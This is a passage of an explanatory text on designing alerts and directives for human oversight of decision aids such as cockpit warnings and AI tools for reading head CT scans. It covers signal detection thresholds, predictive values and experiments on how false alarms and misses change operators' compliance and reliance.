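# Designing alerts and directives for human oversight of AI decision aids

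## Alerts, directives and the person who oversees them

A decision aid is a system that detects problems, classifies cases or recommends actions while a person, called the operator, makes the final decision. Examples include cockpit warning systems, hospital monitors and programs that analyze medical images. Employers and regulators expect the operator to benefit from the aid when it is right and to catch its errors, which is much harder. How well the operator catches errors depends on skill and attention. It also depends on the designer's choices about how much evidence triggers a message, how often messages arrive, and whether they describe a problem or prescribe a response.

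For example, a clinician in an emergency department might read CT scans of the head, mainly to check for acute haemorrhage, which is bleeding inside the skull that needs fast treatment. An AI tool first examines each scan, highlights suspect regions and scores the probability of a haemorrhage. The clinician then looks at the images and decides what to do. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same case in *Keeping an Eye on AI* to illustrate human oversight, and the risks they list are a missed finding, a late diagnosis and an unnecessary medical intervention. The images are the raw data that the clinician can use to check the tool.

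### Three kinds of message

If the tool finds something suspicious, it can put a red mark beside the scan in the clinician's worklist. This mark is an alert, a message that something may need attention, without instructions on what to do. The clinician still has to find out whether there is a bleed and then choose a response.

The tool can instead display "Call neurosurgery now". This is a directive, a message that names an action. It combines two judgements, that the patient has a haemorrhage and that surgeons should come, and either could be wrong. Many aids give both alerts and directives. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a flight-simulation aid that notified people of events and also recommended specific actions.

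A third design gives the system more autonomy. It drafts the message to the surgical team and asks the clinician for permission to send it. Such approval requests have become common with AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task with little direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent that pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Wiener and Curry (1980) raised the underlying question decades earlier in *Flight-Deck Automation*, asking whether an automatic system should change an aircraft's configuration and then inform the pilot, or wait until the pilot had acknowledged the change.

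Work continues if the clinician ignores an alert or a directive, though this may harm the patient. An approval request, however, makes the system wait until the clinician responds, and the quickest way to get it moving again is to click "yes".

(Older writing on warnings divides them up by timing. Ruskin, Rice and Corvin (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reserve "alarm" for a danger already under way and "alert" for one that may come soon, while a "warning" is a standing notice such as a patient's allergy. That scheme helps a designer decide how urgent a signal should be. For oversight the content of the message matters more, and "alert" in the broad sense covers alarms as well.)

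### Four outcomes, and what reliability leaves out

A scan either shows a haemorrhage or does not, and the aid either flags it or stays silent.

| | Haemorrhage | No haemorrhage |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid flags the scan** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Aid stays silent** | Miss | Correct silence |

The clinician can see whether the aid flagged a scan (its row) but has to work out whether the patient has a haemorrhage (its column). How much the clinician can infer from a flag or its absence depends on how rare haemorrhages are and on the aid's threshold, the amount of evidence it needs before it alerts. A careful look at a flagged scan exposes a false alarm, but a miss stays hidden unless somebody reads the unflagged scan just as carefully.

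Real cases do not always fit the categories in the table. Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast. The detector has worked correctly, since there is smoke, but the people in the kitchen consider it a false alarm because there is no fire. Similarly, when the AI flags a haemorrhage that the clinician diagnosed an hour ago, the alert counts as a hit in the table but is a nuisance to the clinician. Ruskin and colleagues point out that an alarm which people merely perceive as false still reduces their trust.

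Reliability is the share of all cases that the aid gets right, whether by alerting correctly or by correctly staying silent. Vendors and users like it because it is a single number, but it doesn't show whether the aid's errors are false alarms or misses, which is what an operator most needs to know. For example, two aids might read the same 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a haemorrhage. The first flags all 100 haemorrhages and 50 healthy scans. The second flags only 50 of the haemorrhages and no healthy scans. Both are right on 950 scans, so both are 95% reliable.

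The two aids call for different checks by the clinician. With the first, every unflagged scan is clear, so the clinician should concentrate on the flagged scans, a third of which are healthy. With the second, every flag is correct, but 50 patients with unflagged scans are bleeding, so those scans need the attention. A clinician who knows only the 95% figure can't tell which group to focus on.

### What the operator does with the message

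Since the aid can err in two ways, it helps to describe the operator's behaviour in two parts. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) separated compliance, which means acting as if there is a problem when the aid alerts, from reliance, which means acting as if all is well when the aid is silent. Ruskin and colleagues explain the two with a fire alarm. People comply with the alarm when they leave the building because it sounds, and they rely on it when they stay at their desks because it has not sounded, though they may never have thought about it.

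In the emergency department, a clinician complies with the aid by opening a flagged scan at once and treating the patient as probably having a bleed. The clinician relies on the aid by leaving unflagged scans until later or only glancing at them. The same clinician can comply often and rely little, or the reverse.

Current AI research often uses "reliance" more loosely than Meyer does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, applies the word to people who take an AI's advice, for example by dropping a wrong first answer in favour of the AI's correct one. Under that usage, obeying a flag and trusting the absence of one both count as reliance, which hides the difference between the two imaginary aids that Meyer's narrower sense preserves.

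Compliance with a hit may save a life, and reliance on a correct silence saves time, which is a large part of why hospitals buy such tools. Either becomes a fault when clinicians depend on the aid's alerts, silence or advice more than its accuracy warrants. This is called over-reliance, though it includes too much compliance as well as too much reliance. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), called it misuse and linked it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They used the term disuse for neglecting an aid that would have helped. Over-reliance is judged against the aid's accuracy, so a single bad outcome does not prove it. A clinician who gives silent scans a quick look may be sensible with the first imaginary aid and reckless with the second.

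Two particular errors follow from over-reliance, and Skitka's report defines both. An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. The clinician skims a silent scan, sees what looks like a normal brain and signs it off, although a thin bleed along the edge of the skull was there to find. (If the same clinician would have overlooked that bleed with no AI in the room, the aid is not to blame, which is why experiments on omission errors need a comparison group that works unaided.)

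A commission error happens when a person follows an aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Suppose a tool marks a bright spot on a scan as a haemorrhage and recommends stopping the patient's blood thinner, but last year's scan shows the same spot, which is an old calcium deposit. A clinician might stop the drug without opening last year's scan, or might open it, see the spot, and believe the tool anyway. Skitka's definition covers both errors, though a remedy for the first might not prevent the second.

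The form of a message can determine which error a clinician makes. If the aid misses a bleed and gives no alert, a clinician who also misses it makes an omission error. If the aid instead displays "No haemorrhage, discharge patient", a clinician who follows that directive makes a commission error. Skitka and her collaborators group both errors under automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence.

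### Why the obvious fixes work against each other

An easy first step for a hospital that fears missed haemorrhages is to make the tool flag more scans. This reduces misses but increases false alarms, and after enough of those, clinicians start to ignore the flags. Wiener and Curry wrote in 1980 that people had long been known to ignore an alarm once they learned from experience that it might be false, and that some cockpit alarms were already being ignored. Some people also disable alarms. Ruskin and colleagues recount that the combustible gas alarm on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had been out of action for a year before the 2010 disaster, so that false alarms would not disturb people's sleep.

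The other approach is to build an aid that is nearly always right. This helps on most days, but Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that operators will not monitor automatic equipment effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long period. Wiener and Curry suspected that the worst case lies somewhere in the middle. Very unreliable equipment keeps people alert and practised at handling failures, while very reliable equipment rarely fails. Equipment in between can look highly reliable for months and then fail when the operator no longer expects it. Their conjecture is worrying for AI tools, many of which are good enough to earn trust but still make mistakes that matter.

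Clinicians also have patients to examine, relatives to call and a queue that grows while they double-check a scan. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency sets in when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. A design that works when a volunteer has nothing else to do may therefore fail on a busy night shift.

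Wiener and Curry describe a crash in which an alert failed to draw the crew's attention to a loss of altitude. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines jet was approaching Miami on a clear night when a landing-gear light failed to come on. The crew left the autopilot to hold the aircraft at 2,000 feet while they took the lamp apart. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft began a slow descent. A chime, audible on the cockpit voice recording, signaled the change in altitude. The crew were busy with the lamp and did not notice the descent before the aircraft hit the ground.

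### From cockpits and control rooms to AI agents

Aviation met these problems early because it added warnings so fast. Wiener and Curry wrote that for years the closest thing to a design philosophy was to install a new device for whatever condition had figured in a recent serious accident. The Boeing 707 had 188 warnings and caution alerts, and the later 747 had 455. Some of these devices did a lot of good. After Congress mandated the ground proximity warning system in 1974, accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically, though pilots kept complaining about its false alarms.

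Crews have erred both by ignoring valid warnings and by acting on false ones. One captain came in to land 61 knots too fast, continued through three ground proximity warnings and ran off the end of the runway. At Denver, a DC-9 crew felt the control column shake during takeoff, which signals an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch were normal, and both pilots had experienced false stall warnings before. They aborted the takeoff anyway, and the aircraft overran the runway, injuring some passengers. Wiener and Curry doubted that the crew had much choice, since the alternative was to take off in an aircraft that might not fly. Even after a history of false alarms, people may still act on the next one when the stakes are high and they have a split second to decide.

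The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 was the turning point for nuclear control rooms. Operators there faced too many alarms and trusted one indicator too much. The U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980) found that more than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and that operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A relief valve had also stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but its light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and disregarded other signs that it was open, and the leak continued for over two hours.

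Writing about process plants four years later, Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in general terms. People cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so designers give the job to an automatic alarm. Only the operator is then left to notice when the alarm is not working, and the operator has less practice and knows less about the current situation than someone who had been running the plant by hand.

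In hospitals, concern about alerts began with bedside monitors. *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) warned that the sheer number of alarms desensitised staff, who then ignored or disabled them. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over roughly four years. A federal database contained reports of more than 560 such deaths over a similar period.

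AI has revived these questions, partly because the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues accept that decades of work on automation already address many of the issues, but they see three things as new: the scale of current systems, their opacity, and the fact that a model's performance can drift over time. Drift is a particular problem for clinicians, because months of experience may teach them where a tool tends to go wrong, and that knowledge can become outdated without any visible change on the screen.

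Agents make the operator's position harder still. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person using an agent is usually also overseeing it, so they have to judge whether each step is safe while trying to get a task done, and after enough approval requests many stop reading closely. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) makes a similar point about people who defend computer networks, and criticises schemes that route decisions to a human without accounting for fatigue. The clinician in the emergency department can check the scan directly, but someone supervising an agent has to follow plans, tool calls and intermediate results that pile up faster than a person can review them, often with no single right answer to compare them with.

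## How the alert threshold and the rarity of problems determine what an alert is worth

The tool in the emergency department gives every scan a score. A high score means a haemorrhage is more likely, but not certain. Some healthy brains score high because an old calcium deposit looks like blood, and some thin bleeds score low. The designer must choose the score at which the red mark appears. *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics* (Swets, 1992) described this choice as turning evidence that comes in degrees into a yes or a no.

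### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes the problem with two bell curves of the same width. One shows the scores of healthy scans, and the other, further to the right, shows the scores of scans with a haemorrhage. The curves overlap, and a score in the overlap could come from either kind of scan. The threshold is a vertical line, and the tool flags every scan to the right of it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the haemorrhage curve that lies to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the healthy curve.

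Moving the line to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. Only a better tool, one that pushes the curves further apart, can reduce misses without adding false alarms. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the tool's sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28, 10% becomes −1.28 and 1% becomes −2.33. A tool with a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate therefore has a d′ of 2.56. A tool that flags scans at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero.

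Since d′ stays the same when the threshold moves, the formula can predict what a new threshold will do. Suppose the designer raises it until the false-alarm rate is 1%. Then z(hit rate) must be 2.56 − 2.33, or about 0.24, which corresponds to a hit rate of 59%. (Real scores seldom form perfect bell curves. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that any observed pair of rates still yields an equivalent d′, but a prediction for a different threshold is then only approximate.)

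*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the same formula to people who look for errors in AI-assisted work. It warns that a test that counts only hits rewards people for being suspicious. Someone who "corrects" every statement catches every error, but their d′ is zero because they also "correct" every accurate statement.

### From the hit rate to the predictive values

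The hit rate is the probability of an alert given a haemorrhage. A clinician looking at a red mark needs the reverse, the probability of a haemorrhage given an alert, which is the positive predictive value (PPV). To get from one to the other, count the alerts. Write p for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Among N scans, N × p have a haemorrhage and the tool flags a share H of them. The other N × (1 − p) are healthy and the tool flags a share F of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts, N cancels out:

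PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The same count among the unflagged scans gives the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that a patient is healthy when the tool is silent:

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

Suppose the hospital now runs its tool on every head scan, including routine ones, and 100 of 10,000 patients have a haemorrhage. The table compares two thresholds for the tool, with d′ fixed at 2.56.

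| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 90% | 59% |
| True alerts | 90 | 59 |
| False alerts | 990 | 99 |
| Missed haemorrhages | 10 | 41 |
| PPV | 8% | 37% |
| NPV | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Reliability | 90.0% | 98.6% |

With the low threshold, eleven out of twelve alerts are wrong, even though the tool catches nine haemorrhages in ten and is working properly. There are 99 healthy patients for every patient with a haemorrhage, so false alerts on even a small share of the healthy patients outnumber all the haemorrhages.

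The NPV of 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because 99% of patients in this group are healthy anyway. The reliability row is even more misleading. Raising the threshold improves reliability from 90% to 98.6% but quadruples the number of missed haemorrhages, and a tool that never flagged anything would be right on 99% of scans.

Rarity has such a large effect because an alert at a given threshold multiplies the odds of a problem by a fixed amount, H/F, whatever those odds were. An alert multiplies them by 9 at the low threshold and by about 59 at the high threshold, but if the problem was rare enough to begin with, it is still unlikely after the alert.

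| How common haemorrhages are | PPV, low threshold | PPV, high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 87% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.6% |

A vendor might test the tool on a collection in which a tenth of the scans show a haemorrhage and truthfully report that half its alerts are correct. A hospital that uses the tool on routine scans will find that 8% of its alerts are correct. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, observed that a low PPV is common in warning systems, even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, cite a finding that well over half the alerts may be false in some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft.

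### When an alert justifies action

A low PPV does not by itself make an alert worthless. People leave a building for a smoke alarm that is probably false, because leaving costs little and staying in a fire could kill them. Let B be the loss that acting prevents when the problem is real, and C the cost of acting when there is no problem. If the probability of a problem is PPV, acting gains B with that probability and loses C the rest of the time. It pays on average when

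PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C

which rearranges to

PPV > C / (B + C)

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975 as a way to decide when to treat an uncertain diagnosis. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write the same expression as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of needless treatment. They note that clinicians have not used the model much, partly because its thresholds often look implausible beside what doctors do. One remedy they propose is to let patients weigh harms and benefits differently. A patient who dreads a treatment's side effects more than the disease has a larger H, and so needs a higher probability of disease before accepting treatment.

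Suppose that acting on an alert at the hospital means calling in the surgical team. The team would have to leave other urgent patients, so suppose also that a needless call does a tenth of the harm that a timely one prevents. Then B is 10 times C, and the rule requires a PPV above 1/11, or about 9%. Alerts from the high threshold are well above this, at 37%. Alerts from the low threshold are just below it, at 8%, and a clinician with no other information would do better to ignore all 1,080 of them. If B were 50 times C, the required PPV would drop to 2%, and both kinds of alert would justify a call.

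A faster way to get the same answer is to compare B/C with the ratio of false alerts to true ones. B/C has to be larger than this ratio, which is 11 to 1 with the low threshold and about 1.7 to 1 with the high threshold.

Clinicians usually have evidence beyond the alert itself. Suppose that a quick look at a flagged scan gives the clinician evidence with a d′ of 1, much weaker than the tool's 2.56, and that the clinician's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. If B is 10 times C, the best policy is to call the surgeons only when what the clinician sees is at least 1.1 times as likely with a haemorrhage as without one. A clinician who follows this policy acts on about 330 of the 1,080 alerts and dismisses the other 750, for a gain of roughly 320 times C. Calling the surgeons for every alert loses 90 times C, and ignoring every alert gains nothing.

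So a clinician who dismisses more than two thirds of the alerts may be using the tool as well as anyone could. But about 31 of the dismissed alerts are real haemorrhages, and an investigator who checks the log for any one of them will see that the tool raised an alert and the clinician dismissed it. The clinician's overall policy may still have been sound, but to judge that, the investigator would need the PPV and the relative harms of missed haemorrhages and false alarms, which aren't in the log of a single case.

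### When to check, including when the aid is silent

Besides calling the surgeons or doing nothing, the clinician can open the scan and read it properly, which takes time but usually settles the matter. Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets two cut-offs. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower cut-off, test first between the two, and treat at once above the upper one.

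If a check always gives the right answer and its burden is T, checking is better than ignoring the alert when T is less than PPV × B, and better than acting at once when T is less than (1 − PPV) × C. With the low threshold and B at 10 times C, a check is therefore worth making if T is less than about 0.8 times C. Alerts that did not justify calling the surgeons do justify looking at the scan, unless looking is nearly as burdensome as a needless call.

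The same reasoning applies when the aid is silent, with the probability of a missed problem, 1 − NPV, in place of the PPV. An operator should act despite silence only when 1 − NPV is greater than C/(B + C), and should check despite silence when

(1 − NPV) × B > T

One unflagged scan in 892 contains a haemorrhage with the low threshold, compared with about one in 240 with the high threshold. Suppose the hospital judges that finding one haemorrhage is worth the time of 500 careful reads. Unflagged scans are then worth reading only with the high threshold. A manager who raises the threshold to spare clinicians some false alarms has in effect given them 9,842 unflagged scans to read. If nobody reads those scans, the hospital misses 31 more haemorrhages than it would with the low threshold.

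Checks can also be wrong, so teaching material from UCSF, the health-sciences university in San Francisco, includes the check's error rates. If the check has a hit rate h and a false-alarm rate f, it is worth making when the odds of a problem exceed (fC + T)/(hB − T). A hurried read has a lower h, so the odds of a problem must be higher for reading to be worthwhile. This matters most for scans without an alert, where haemorrhages are rare and an inattentive reader finds few of them.

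### Aid and operator as one detector

So far the aid has had a fixed threshold and the operator has adapted to it. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed the aid and the operator together. They considered flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a person then examines the data and confirms or rejects the alarm. They modelled the pair as a single detection system whose two components receive information about the same events through separate noisy channels. The channels are partly correlated, because whatever obscures a problem from one component often obscures it from the other.

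In such a system, the operator also has a threshold and should adjust it depending on whether the aid has raised an alert. Douer and Meyer (2019) show how in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. An unaided operator calculates the best threshold from the base rate and the payoffs. An aided operator uses the same formula, but replaces the base rate with the PPV after an alert and with 1 − NPV when there is no alert. The operator should therefore need less evidence to conclude that there is a problem after an alert, and more evidence without one.

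Meyer and Kuchar give an example in which aid and operator both have a d′ of 1, problems are as common as non-problems, and a false alarm costs half as much as a miss. Measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two curves, the operator's best threshold is −0.69 without the aid, −1.32 after an alert and 0.31 after silence. (People generally move their thresholds less than they should, a matter for the next section.)

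Even when the operator gets all this right, combining operator and aid improves sensitivity surprisingly little. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best sensitivity (d′) the pair can reach if their errors are independent. If each has a d′ of 1, together they reach about 1.3. An aid with a d′ of 0.5 raises the same operator to 1.08. If the aid has a d′ of 2, adding the operator raises the total to 2.06, a gain that hardly justifies the operator's salary. The gains are small partly because the aid gives only a yes-or-no output. If the operator could see the strength of the aid's evidence, which graded alerts try to show, the two equal detectors could reach 1.41.

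Independence is a generous assumption, since the tool and the clinician look at the same image and a faint bleed is hard for both to see. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, varied how much people's information overlapped with an automatic alarm's. Joint sensitivity fell as the overlap grew, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when the overlap was large, which they considered more realistic. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) found a similar pattern when people and current AI models classified the same images. Working together raised accuracy by 4.2% for pairs whose errors were weakly correlated, but by a statistically insignificant 0.3% for pairs whose errors were strongly correlated.

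A person using an alert can also detect problems less well than the alert would alone. In a 2012 experiment reported in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler), 60 students searched blurred images for the digit 3 with the help of a red or green cue. In the conditions with the more accurate cues, the cue alone had a d′ of 3.03, while the students using it achieved 2.05 in their first aided block and 2.39 in their second. They would have scored higher by copying the cue. Adding an operator does not guarantee better detection, but this result is a poor argument for removing people, because a laboratory cue, unlike a deployed aid, cannot drift or encounter a kind of image nobody anticipated.

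### Why the best threshold for the aid may be wrong for the pair

Engineers usually set the alert threshold to give the aid by itself the best balance of hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting will not give the best performance for the aid and operator together, which depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the way the operator monitors.

In the hospital example, B is still 10 times C. Suppose at first that every alert summons the surgeons automatically. Over the 10,000 scans, the low threshold loses 90 times C, and the high threshold gains about 490 times C. An engineer who evaluates only the tool will therefore choose the high threshold.

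Adding a clinician between the tool and the surgeons changes which threshold is better. The clinician reads only the flagged scans, recognises 90% of the real haemorrhages among them and dismisses 95% of the false alarms. With the low threshold, 81 haemorrhages and about 50 false alarms reach the surgeons, a gain of about 760 times C. With the high threshold, 53 haemorrhages and 5 false alarms reach them, a gain of about 530 times C. The low threshold is now better because the clinician can remove false alarms but cannot catch a haemorrhage that the tool never flagged.

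This calculation leaves out the time the clinician spends reading alerts. The low threshold produces 922 more alerts to read, and once the burden of reading each one exceeds about a quarter of C, the high threshold is better again. The best setting therefore depends on how busy the operator is. Sorkin and Woods likewise argued that designers could make large gains by adjusting the automatic monitor to the operator's workload.

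Review also reduces hits. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a security team whose analyst checks alerts about possible attacks. When the analyst has time for only 12% of the alerts, 12.6% of harmless events still lead to action and the team detects 97.1% of attacks. When the analyst reviews every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%, because the analyst, who is right 90% of the time, dismisses some real attacks. These figures come from a model, and a real analyst's accuracy would probably change with the workload. Whether the drop in false alarms justifies the additional missed attacks depends on B and C.

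### Why designers set thresholds low, and when they are right

Most designers choose a low threshold anyway. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, call this the engineering fail-safe approach and explain it by the costs, since in safety-critical work a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. The theory agrees up to a point. For an aid that triggers the action by itself, the best threshold is the score at which the haemorrhage curve is higher than the healthy curve by a factor of

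β = [(1 − p)/p] × (C/B)

More harmful misses lower both β and the threshold, while rarer problems raise both. In the hospital's case, the low threshold is optimal when B is 99 times C, and the high threshold is optimal when B is about 7 times C. Of the two, the low threshold is better when B exceeds about 29 times C. A brain haemorrhage seems to meet that condition easily if acting means a second scan, but this is much less obvious if acting means opening the skull.

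The formula also assumes that whoever sets the threshold bears all the consequences. A designer who is held responsible for every miss, but not for the clinicians' time, will set the threshold too low for the hospital as a whole.

Wickens and Colcombe found experimental evidence for low thresholds. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, a stand-in for flying, while they watched a traffic display for aircraft on a conflicting course. In one experiment, the aid made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in each block of 80 aircraft. In another, with different pilots and a lower threshold, it made 4 misses and 16 false alarms. The pilots with the second aid detected conflicts far better (a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and tracked the target more accurately. The two aids were almost equally sensitive, and Wickens and Colcombe admit that they cannot fully explain the size of the improvement.

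A dissertation by Colcombe reports four experiments with a similar display, in which aids with higher false-alarm rates made people worse at their other tasks, both tracking and remembering. Low thresholds may therefore help with the task the aid supports but worsen performance on everything else the operator has to do.

Conditions in the favourable experiments also suited a low threshold. About half of the aircraft were on a conflicting course, so 70% of the alerts were true even at the lower setting. Wickens and Colcombe caution against extending the result to rare events, for which the PPV may be well below 50%. They report Sorkin and Woods's finding that the aid and operator together outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is fairly low.

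A low threshold is therefore easiest to defend when misses are very harmful, checks are quick, problems are not too rare, and the operator has time to read every alert carefully. The last condition is the hardest to guarantee. In the hospital example, with B at 10 times C, the low threshold did better because the clinician recognised 90% of the real haemorrhages among 1,080 alerts. If the number of false alarms reduced that figure to below about 64%, while a clinician with only 158 alerts to read stayed at 90%, the high threshold would do better.

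## How false alarms and missed events change operators' behaviour

Researchers have tested whether people keep checking alerts carefully when many are false, mostly with students in simplified flight simulators. Some students get an aid that raises false alarms, others get one that misses problems, and the researchers record how each group's behaviour changes.

### Meyer's model

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance implies that false alarms, which lower the PPV, should make people comply less with alerts. Misses, which lower the NPV, should make people rely less on silence. The two effects should be independent. For example, a clinician whose tool often flags healthy scans but has never missed a bleed would be expected to double-check the flagged scans and continue leaving the others unchecked.

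The two errors should also harm different tasks. Suppose a drone pilot searches a camera image for targets while an aid monitors the aircraft's system gauges. If the aid often raises false alarms, the pilot may finish inspecting the image before checking the gauges, take time to confirm that something is wrong, or not check at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and here it means that the pilot responds late or not at all to real system failures. If the aid often misses failures, the pilot has to keep glancing at the gauges even when there is no alert. This leaves less time to search for targets, so the search suffers, but the pilot should still respond to every alert at once.

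Lowering an aid's threshold should therefore make people less compliant and more reliant. The effect on their other work is harder to predict. Wickens and Colcombe point out that operators who trust the aid when it is silent have more attention to spare, but that the extra alerts interrupt them more often.

### What drone pilots did, and where they looked

Dixon and Wickens reported an early test in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006). In two experiments, 32 and 24 participants flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. The gauges had green and red zones, so they took almost no effort to read, and an aid sounded an alert when it detected a failure. With the less reliable aids, false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks.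 Dixon and Wickens concluded that compliance and reliance were relatively independent, as Meyer's model predicts.

In *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) later compared these results with performance without an aid. Performance fell most with aids that were 64% reliable, by 0.78 standard deviations when the aid was prone to false alarms and by 0.68 when it was prone to misses. With an 80% reliable aid, performance did not differ significantly from performance without one.

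Performance scores show that a task suffered but not where the person's attention went. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, therefore tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar drone simulation. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were 60% reliable. In a session with ten system failures, one of the 60% reliable aids made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. The experimenters told pilots whether to expect mostly false alarms or mostly misses.

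| | No aid | Perfect aid | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing time on the gauges | 13% | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| Viewing time on the camera image | 50% | 59% | 56% | 46% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

(The delay runs from the alert to the first look at the gauges, or from the failure itself for pilots without an aid. The viewing times come from quieter periods.)

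Most of the results fit the model. Pilots whose aid missed failures looked more at the gauges and less at the camera image than pilots with no aid. When an alert did sound, they turned to the gauges as quickly as pilots with a perfect aid. Pilots whose aid raised false alarms waited 16 seconds before looking. They also took about 19 seconds longer to report a failure than pilots with a perfect aid. Since the delay before looking explains only 11.5 seconds of that, Wickens and colleagues infer that the pilots spent the rest checking the gauges to make sure the alert was true.

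Pilots whose aid was prone to false alarms spent 11% of their time on the gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid, which was not a significant difference. They should have spent much less time there than pilots with no aid, because their aid missed only one failure and they could fairly safely rely on its silence. False alarms seem to have made them distrust the aid's silence as well as its alarms. The groups were small, at about ten pilots each, and some of the differences in the table are only marginally significant.

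### When false alarms weaken reliance too

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms affect both compliance and reliance. They thought the earlier drone data hinted at this, but two or three errors per person were too few to tell, so they ran an experiment with more errors and a more sensitive measure. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to combine two scales into one value and work out whether it lay within a range that changed on every trial. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure.

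One aid caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms, so its positive predictive value (PPV) was 56% and its negative predictive value (NPV) was 100%. Another raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures, so its PPV was 100% and its NPV was 56%. Both were 60% reliable, and the students using them knew which kind of error to expect. The remaining students had a perfect aid or no aid.

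Misses changed students' behaviour as the model predicts. When the miss-prone aid sounded an alert, students responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid (0.41 seconds). At that speed, they were probably obeying the alert without reading the gauge. They watched closely when the aid was silent, and accepted its silence in only 5% of the trials where it had missed a failure. Their tracking was worse, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or no aid.

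False alarms did more damage than misses. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, while students with no aid found the same failures in 0.91 seconds. They still agreed with 35% of the false alarms, and their d′ for detecting failures was 2.04, compared with 3.03 without an aid and 2.61 with the miss-prone aid. Their tracking error, measured before any alert or failure in each trial, averaged 243, which was much worse than with a perfect aid but not statistically different from the miss-prone group's. This aid never missed a failure, so an ideal operator would have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded.

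Dixon and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Frequent alerts may disrupt other work. People notice false alarms more easily than misses, so they may come to see the aid as generally error-prone without distinguishing between the two kinds of error. Or they may look at the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster. This last explanation deserves more weight than Dixon and colleagues give it. They doubt it because the students' decisions were slow, but this aid raised an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, always 5 to 12 seconds after the start. A student who expects an alert within seconds, and expects nearly half of the alerts to be false, has a good reason to start reading a difficult gauge early. The poor tracking may therefore partly reflect preparation for alerts, not distrust of the aid when it is silent.

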